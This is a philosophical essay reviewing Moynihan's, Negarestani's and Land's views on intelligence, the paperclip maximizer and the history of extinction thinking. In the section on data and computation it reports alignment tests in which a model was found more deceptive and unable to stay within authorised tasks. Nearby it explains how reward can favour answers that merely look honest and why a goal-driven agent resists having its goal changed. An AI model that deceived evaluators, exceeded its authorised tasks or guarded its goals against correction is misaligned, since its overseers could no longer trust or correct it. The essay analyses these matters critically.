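Land answers that reality is the test, since an intelligence that improves itself will outcompete one that does not. In the 2025 talk that Triple Ampersand published, Negarestani replies that even if this prediction is true, winning a competition is not the same as being right. He takes up Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini's distinction between being selected and being selected *for*. A trait may spread only because it accompanies a useful one, so its survival does not show what was good about it. He also discusses Vincent Le, a defender of Land who expects superior intelligences to filter out our idealisations better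 than reasoning can. Le may be right about what will happen, but "better" again implies a standard, which the filter does not provide.

Moynihan calls Land's attitude Tenebrosity, from the Latin for darkness. Tenebrous philosophers use obscurity or sheer abundance as an excuse for not answering for what they say. Moynihan's model is Mr Mystic, a character in Thomas Love Peacock's satirical novel *Melincourt* (1817), who lives on a foggy "Island of Pure Intelligence", uses a torch that gives off darkness, and defines philosophy as "wilful blindness".

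The opposite is Tenacity, which means holding on to a standard one keeps failing to meet, and letting others challenge and correct one's claims. Moynihan thinks our poor record at reasoning is no argument against reason, just as frequent perjury does not release witnesses from the duty to tell the truth. Tenacity is also riskier, because only someone who accepts a standard can fall short of it.

Negarestani had told Gironi that philosophy's first priority should be "semantic transparency". Moynihan agrees in principle, but his own wording in the review is not always transparent, as when he warns readers against "metagrobolizing".

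### Would a mind keep making paperclips?

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is an imaginary superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, using up everything within reach, including us. It illustrates his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Moynihan thinks such fears are "likely overwrought". He relies on Negarestani's claim that an agent with the full range of human conceptual abilities can have neither "indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if its makers wired it to maximize paperclips. It would understand that it could question its goal, and so could give it up.

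Moynihan says that Land and Bostrom both make the mistake of picturing an advanced mind as something that maximises a quantity, with no room to ask whether the quantity is worth having. The overlap is surprising, because Land rejects the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom regards self-preservation and the acquisition of resources as useful means to almost any goal, whereas Land thinks such drives are the only real goals. Land therefore expects a machine devoted to paperclips to lose out to one devoted to its own intelligence.

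Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is about the word "intelligence". In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom defined it as "capacity for instrumental reasoning", or skill at finding means to ends. On this definition, the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny, since skill at finding means does not imply any particular end. Bostrom even allowed that moral truths might move a fully rational agent, but he argued that a machine could be superb at instrumental reasoning while lacking whatever else full rationality requires. Moynihan's argument applies only to machines that meet those further requirements. He and Bostrom could therefore both be right, in which case Moynihan's argument gives no reassurance about a machine that is good only at finding means.

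But even if the maximizer is a full reasoner, being able to revise its goal does not give it a reason to do so. A man who has looked after his brother for years can ask himself whether to continue, and may decide that he should. When the maximizer asks itself whether to go on making paperclips, it can judge only by what it cares about, which is paperclips. Stopping would mean fewer of them, so it carries on. In the same paper, Bostrom made the general point that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal from change.

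A neorationalist would reply that this machine already cares about more than paperclips. It wants true beliefs about the supply of steel, it rejects plans that contradict themselves, and it can recognise a bad argument for making more paperclips. To do any of this, it must accept standards that it did not get from its goal. Moynihan argues more briefly that objectivity requires judgement, that judgement requires measuring things against the good, and that "the good entails the better". Anyone who grasps the word "better" can ask whether more paperclips would be better. If Negarestani is right that reasoners learn to ask such questions by answering to others, the machine cannot ask only the questions that suit it.

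This makes the maximizer stranger than it first appeared, but it does not refute Bostrom, because standards for what to believe do not settle what to want. The machine could hold its beliefs about steel to strict standards and still judge every action by how many paperclips it produces. Neorationalists need to show that anyone who reasons about facts must also justify their aims to others. Wolfendale has the same difficulty in moving from a being's own freedom to everyone else's. Even if they succeeded, the reassurance would be limited, because a mind that can revise its goals without end might adopt goals that are worse for us.

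### More data, more computation

Borrowing a phrase from Wolfendale, Moynihan also denied that anyone could "brute force" general intelligence by adding more data and computing power. He thought a machine might be far better than us at compressing and predicting data and still not have a mind, because a mind has to select what matters and explain it. Negarestani had said much the same to Mackay, arguing that accumulating learning algorithms would not by itself produce standards for appraising and revising what they learn.

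Developers went on to train far larger models on far more data. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach, but "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

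Mathematical proof has stricter standards of right and wrong than most activities. Moynihan had written that anyone who reduces possibility to mere power loses the "ability to select between sound and unsound inferences". He was wrong if he meant that systems built by scaling up data and computation would never acquire that ability.

He could reply that data and computation did not do it alone. Lean rejects any proof step that does not follow. Developers train their models by rewarding answers that people or automatic tests rate as correct, and the text the models learn from is full of people correcting one another. On this account Claude had guardians, as Kanzi did. Moynihan praises Negarestani for treating computation as "games of refutations", which fairly describes a program that proposes steps to a checker and tries again when the checker rejects them.

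This is a good reply, but it leaves his argument much weaker. Engineers have always scored their models' outputs against something, so hardly any of them made the mistake he attacked. If a checker and a reward can supply the norms, the argument also gives no reason to expect larger models to fail at anything in particular.

He could still ask whether the model follows the rules of proof or merely conforms to them. Lean cannot settle that, since it accepts a valid step whether or not the prover understood it. It also cannot confirm that the formal statement at the top of the proof expresses what Riemann meant. People have to judge that. Negarestani's test would be whether the model stands by its claims, withdraws them when shown to be wrong, and recognizes what else it must then give up. Models often do all of this in conversation. A critic who thinks they are only imitating reasoning has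 to say what a real reasoner would do differently.

The reassurance about goals is less convincing than the argument about norms. Reuters (September 2026) reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

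Training had given GPT-6.1 Astra norms too, but they were not reliably the ones OpenAI wanted. An answer that only looks honest to the scorer can earn the same reward as an honest one. The model's bad behaviour in tests does not reveal a fixed final goal, so it does not show that the model is a paperclip maximizer. But it is a reason to doubt that greater ability brings better aims. Negarestani remarks in the Triple Ampersand talk that deception can exploit a practice governed by rules but cannot replace it. He is right that liars depend on other people's honesty, but this does little to help the people they deceive.

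In *A Darkness unto Itself* (TripleAmpersand Journal, October 2026), Negarestani stands by his book's account of what makes an agent rational, but no longer takes Kanzi's development as the likely path for AI. He now thinks that systems can become increasingly capable of acting without the "rational integration" he associates with a mind like ours. This saves the argument based on norms, but it means that Moynihan's verdict on paperclips applies to very little, since it only concerned machines that develop as Kanzi did.

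## From the critique of Land to X-Risk: why extinction matters

In his review of Negarestani, Moynihan accused Land of having no measure of a better mind except that there is more of it. In February 2020 he made a similar charge against people who look forward to human extinction. His essay *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, published in the fourteenth issue of the Slovenian journal *Šum*, argues that they have not understood what they are asking for. The editors described the essay as "a short history of catastrophism" when they announced the launch in *Šum*'s *Ljubljanastrophe!*.

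### The biped that always comes back

Moynihan argues that for most of Western history, people could imagine floods and burning cities but not the permanent end of humanity, because they assumed nature never loses anything for good. In the 1680s the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle held that no species can "totally perish" in an infinite universe, since each will come back to populate some new world. Denis Diderot, who edited the *Encyclopédie*, thought much the same.

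If a comet killed everyone, nature would still be able to produce human beings, and on this view it sooner or later produces everything it can. Extinction would therefore be temporary. Diderot said that "the biped animal who carries the name man" would return after "several hundreds of millions of years".

Lovejoy's Principle of Plenitude does not imply this by itself, because it requires only that humans exist at some time, and they already have. Diderot also had to assume that an extinct animal can come back. The palaeontologist Louis Dollo gave people reason to doubt this in the 1890s, when he argued that evolution does not return to an earlier state.

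A return would not cancel the harm either, because the comet's victims would still be dead and bipeds in the distant future would not make up for them. The belief in a return does remove a further loss, everything people might have gone on to do. Moynihan's claim that extinction used to have no real stakes is convincing only about this further loss, though it is the one that most concerns researchers on existential risk.

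Moynihan's best evidence comes from geology. In a post for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, he shows that people went on expecting lost creatures to return even after accepting that species die out. Robert Hooke wrote that earthquakes had left some species "quite lost", and Edmond Halley suggested that a comet could destroy every living thing, but both assumed that humanity would reappear afterwards. Fossils alone did not convince Charles Lyell, a leading geologist, that extinction was permanent. In the 1830s he still thought that "the iguanodon might reappear in the woods" if the right conditions returned.

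### Sade, Schopenhauer and the Exterminator

According to Moynihan, the Marquis de Sade was the first person to recommend human extinction. In *Philosophy in the Bedroom* (1795), Sade observed that other species had vanished without dimming the stars, and concluded that wiping out the human race would do nature a service. He was arguing against the French state, which wanted more births, and against moralists who condemned any sex that could not produce them. Sade reasoned that if nature wastes life on a vast scale, sex that cannot produce children is the most natural kind.

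Moynihan thinks that Sade kept the belief he was mocking, that people should follow nature. Earlier moralists had recommended this because they thought nature just, while Sade recommended it even though he thought nature destructive. If nature has no morals, neither recommendation follows. In the terms of the Negarestani review, Sade exchanged prudent plenitude for pollent plenitude but still used nature to justify conduct.

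Sade also kept the idea that two-legged creatures like us would return. If destruction is nature's chief law, there must always be something left to destroy, so he wrote that our disappearance would restore nature's creative power and lead to "new constructions". Schopenhauer ran into the same difficulty. He thought the human race would die out if everyone adopted his ascetic ideal, but he also held that ours is the worst of all possible worlds, because a worse one could not survive. He took the fossils of monstrous animals as relics of worlds that had failed in this way. After thousands of years of death, he wrote, "there is still nothing lost". Moynihan objects that suffering can only be endless if there is always someone to suffer, so anyone who makes it a permanent feature of the universe cannot also believe that it will end with us.

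Land gave the idea an astronomical setting in "Exterminator" (2014). Robin Hanson had proposed a Great Filter, some step that stops lifeless matter from becoming a visible spacefaring civilization, to explain why we see no sign of anyone else. Land described this filter as a hunter and called it the "archetype of horroristic ontology". Moynihan compares this to the church court at Autun that put rats on trial in 1522 for eating the barley. A filter has no intentions, and nobody knows which step it is. If it was the origin of life, we have already passed it.

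Moynihan argues that Land needs sufferers too, and quotes *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), in which Land describes death as a "temporary refreshment" before matter rushes back into life. The quotation fits the charge, but the book is 22 years older than "Exterminator", and a filter could destroy every existing civilization even if no more ever arose.

The objection fails against a more modest pessimist, who thinks only that life contains more pain than it is worth. She recommends stopping suffering because she believes it can stop, so she does not regard it as a law of nature. Moynihan needs a different argument to answer her.

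### Fichte's summons

He finds one in J. G. Fichte, who published *The Vocation of Man* in 1800, within a few years of Sade's most violent books. Moynihan borrows three of Fichte's terms. *Anstoß* is the check or shock a mind receives when it runs into something it did not expect and cannot wish away. *Aufforderung* is a summons. *Bestimmung* is a vocation, the task of self-improvement that rational beings take on and cannot complete in any finite time.

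Moynihan argues that events are disasters only for someone with expectations and standards. Similarly, a comet that arrives a month early is a problem for an astronomer, though not for someone with no interest in getting comets right. She has committed herself to explaining comets by laws that hold everywhere, so she tries to improve her theory. In Moynihan's account, as people came to recognise larger disasters, they likewise learned to plan on a larger scale. The silent sky is the greatest shock so far. It suggests that minds are rare and easily lost, and he takes it as a call to a "Kardashev-scale vocation", named after the astronomer who ranked civilizations by the energy they control.

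Moynihan changes Fichte's idea of the summons here. In Fichte's theory of right, it comes from another rational being, who treats me as free and expects a response, much as Kanzi's guardians do in Negarestani's story. An empty sky contains no such being, and Moynihan cannot consistently imagine one there after criticising Land for seeing a hunter in it. He can say that the summons comes from our own standards and that the silence only prompts us to apply them, but his argument then depends on whether those standards require us to survive.

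### Would the loss be absolute?

Moynihan holds that values are rules for judging, not facts. He infers that nobody can settle what humanity is worth by counting, whether they count our good and bad deeds or the number of inhabited planets. Because we can hold ourselves to standards we have never met, the human project amounts to more than any list of what has happened. Moynihan concludes that its end would be a loss of "absolute" scope, not confined to any particular time or place.

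The first part is a good answer to misanthropes who want the project to stop because of our bad record. But the conclusion does not follow. No list of past games fully captures the rules of chess either, yet if everyone forgot chess, it would be a pity but hardly an absolute loss. A value can be irreducible to facts and still be small. Kant called moral demands unconditional because they bind people whatever they want. Moynihan takes this claim about the authority of moral demands and treats it as a claim about how great a loss would be.

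Moynihan's second argument is that people could form the idea of extinction only after they had taken responsibility for their own thinking, so those who now use it to call for our end are "genealogically illegitimate". This is surprising, because his *Spinal Catastrophism* had shown what goes wrong when someone judges beliefs by their origins. The pessimist does rely on standards when she argues, and she would contradict herself if she said that no argument is better than another. But she can follow those standards and still argue, without contradiction, that humanity should end.

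Moynihan has also made a more modest argument, which holds up better. People who know that their values may be mistaken have a reason to survive long enough to find out. Bostrom calls this option value. It is a strong reason to avoid anything irreversible, but how strong depends on how likely we are to learn something worth waiting for, so it does not make extinction an absolute loss.

Brassier had drawn a very different lesson from extinction, that thinking need not serve survival. Moynihan agrees that thought reaches beyond life, but adds that somebody has to do the thinking, and turns the survival of thinkers into a duty. This duty is hard to reconcile with the cosmology in *Nihil Unbound*, because nobody can keep reason going forever if matter itself eventually falls apart. Moynihan can reply that people are bound by standards they will never fully meet, and that may be enough to justify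 trying. But this does not explain why an inevitable end would be an absolute loss if it came early.

### From the essay to the book

Moynihan (2020) presented this history as an academic paper, *Existential risk and human extinction*, in the journal *Futures*. Three new sciences made extinction thinkable. Geologists uncovered past catastrophes, demographers began to treat humanity as a single population, and probability theory gave people a way to estimate distant dangers. He thought a change in philosophy was just as important. This was the idea that people lay down moral rules for themselves, which he credits above all to Kant. On FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, he put this more simply by calling value "something made", so there will be none if nobody is left to make it.

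Moynihan distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. Judgement Day reveals and completes a moral order, whereas extinction would leave nobody to judge anything. In his slogan, apocalypse provides "a sense of an ending" and extinction is "the ending of sense". He told the FUTURES Podcast that in medieval cosmology even hell, at the centre of the Earth, had inhabitants. He could think of hardly any films in which humanity disappears and the world carries on, since disaster films nearly always leave survivors to look at the ruins.

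*X-Risk* presents today's research on existential risk as the continuation of this Enlightenment project. Much of the language comes from the Fichte essay. In passages quoted by the critic Tyler Harper, Moynihan writes that the human being has a vocation "to liberate itself from its own extinction", recommends "the path of bioenhancement", and suggests that growing up may mean realising that "we must leave Earth and our evolutionary past behind". These lines echo Negarestani's open-ended revision of the human and Brassier's Prometheanism. Moynihan adds the aim of keeping reason in existence, which neither had emphasised.

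But the history behind the book came largely from elsewhere. In the notes to the Fichte essay, Moynihan mentions Brassier only as Meillassoux's translator, and Negarestani not at all. He takes plenitude from Lovejoy's *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) and *Ordnungsschwund*, the loss of a rationally ordered cosmos, from the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg. Late medieval theologians wanted to hold that God had been free to create any world, so they denied that nature had to conform to reason. If nature does not conform to reason, people can learn what it is like only by observing it, and they cannot assume they are safe in it. This pious argument thus led, by accident, to both experimental science and a new sense of danger.

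Moynihan drew on *The Great Silence* (2018), by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, when writing about the absence of any sign of alien life. Ćirković endorsed *X-Risk*, as did Anders Sandberg, Moynihan's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute's founder, Bostrom, had set out the modern concept of existential risk.

### Faith, physics and eugenics

The philosopher Émile P. Torres gives a different history in *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024), which runs from the earliest Greek philosophers to the present, and a shorter version in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026). Torres agrees that the ancients expected humanity to come back. Xenophanes, for example, thought everyone would disappear and then return as the cosmic cycle went on. Christianity then made even a temporary disappearance almost unthinkable, because people believed they had immortal souls and a part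 in God's plan. In Torres's account, extinction became believable only in the nineteenth century, as Christianity declined. Byron imagined a world without people in his poem "Darkness" (1816), and in the 1850s physicists realised that the second law of thermodynamics would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

Torres therefore credits declining faith and new physics, while Moynihan gives much of the credit to moral philosophy. Some of Moynihan's own examples fit Torres's account better. Around 1750 the surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat left it unclear whether people would return after the next collapse of the world. A shocked reviewer demanded an answer, and Le Cat had to defend himself against a charge of unorthodoxy. Lyell faced up to human extinction in the late 1850s because of evolution, not ethics. But Diderot had given up Christianity and still expected humans to return, so losing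 one's faith was not enough. Moynihan is right that people also had to abandon some further assumption. It may have been a confusion of value with fact, as he thinks, or a mistake about how evolution works.

Torres also distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species disappears for ever, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no worthy successors. Moynihan's argument applies only to final extinction. He wants to protect reason, and he says in the Fichte essay that its task does not depend on any one species or planet. If other reasoners carried on, he would have no grounds for calling the end of human beings an absolute loss. Neorationalists can accept that, but many people value human beings for other reasons.

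In the harshest review, *Elites Against Extinction*, Harper (2021) calls *X-Risk* "wildly Panglossian" and says the word "eugenics" never appears in it. Many of those most worried about humanity's survival in the early twentieth century were eugenicists. In *Daedalus* (1923), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilization from "the less desirable members of the population", who were having too many children. Moynihan describes Haldane's programme as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley warned that humanity would destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics. Harper does not accuse Moynihan of bad faith, but thinks the omission was deliberate, and dangerous in a book that recommends bioenhancement.

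Harper's examples are also a problem for Moynihan's main thesis that people had to separate values from facts before they could care about extinction. The eugenicists cared about it intensely while treating their prejudices about class and fitness as biological findings. Moynihan does not seem to have replied to Harper. His usual answer to such complaints is that people's failure to live up to an ideal does not discredit the ideal. That defends taking responsibility for our future, but it does not excuse leaving the eugenicists' part out of the history.

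### After *X-Risk*

In 2019 Moynihan played down fears of a paperclip maximizer. When RNZ interviewed him in May 2025, he said that some of the paths ahead lead to "wholesale destruction" within decades, "maybe even years", though he did not single out AI and declined to give odds. He described AI as an extension of something old, because intelligence "has never been brain-bound". People learn what they are capable of by copying their parents and communities, he said, and their tools have always changed them. If things go well, he said, we will cooperate with more powerful systems and our interests will change as a result, but the process will never arrive at a utopia.

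Kanzi's education and Negarestani's open-ended revision are recognisable here, without the talk of norms. Moynihan now worried about the loss of autonomy. Single cells gave up their independence when they combined into bodies, and he thought people might have to do the same if the world became much more tightly coordinated. *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* takes up this idea, beginning with a 1930 London play in which humanity builds a machine in the Sahara that ends up doing all the world's thinking. He has not withdrawn his verdict on paperclips, but he has turned from a single machine with a fixed goal to a collective that nobody planned. He said little to RNZ about how to judge whether our interests were changing for the better.

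His historical account changed more. *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (Moynihan, 2026) replaces plenitude with a distinction from physics. An ergodic system keeps revisiting all its possible states, so nothing makes a lasting difference in the long run. A non-ergodic system can enter a state that it never leaves, and for a species, extinction is such a state. In 2020 Moynihan had accused Land and other heirs of Sade of cowardice for clinging to a version of the belief that everything recurs. He now thinks earlier generations could reasonably hold that belief because they lacked evidence of the universe's age.

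In 1953 the anthropologist Loren Eiseley saw that if the universe had a beginning and will have an end, there is no infinity of time in which humans might arise again. Astronomers found strong support for the Big Bang in 1964, but many biologists still assumed that evolution tends towards something like us. In the 1980s they learned that an asteroid had probably killed the dinosaurs, which made our own existence look like luck. Moynihan calls the resulting outlook "Deep Possibility", the recognition that far more is possible than will ever happen.

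He still cites Blumenberg and Brandom, but the bibliography lists nothing by Kant, Fichte, Brassier, Negarestani or Land. The idea of a vocation now appears only in plain sentences such as "We can make what we are."

Because the new account does not depend on any theory of value, it explains better than the old one why extinction would be permanent, but it cannot explain why extinction would be bad. If laboratories destroyed their last samples of smallpox, for example, the virus would be gone from the universe for ever, and hardly anyone would think that bad.
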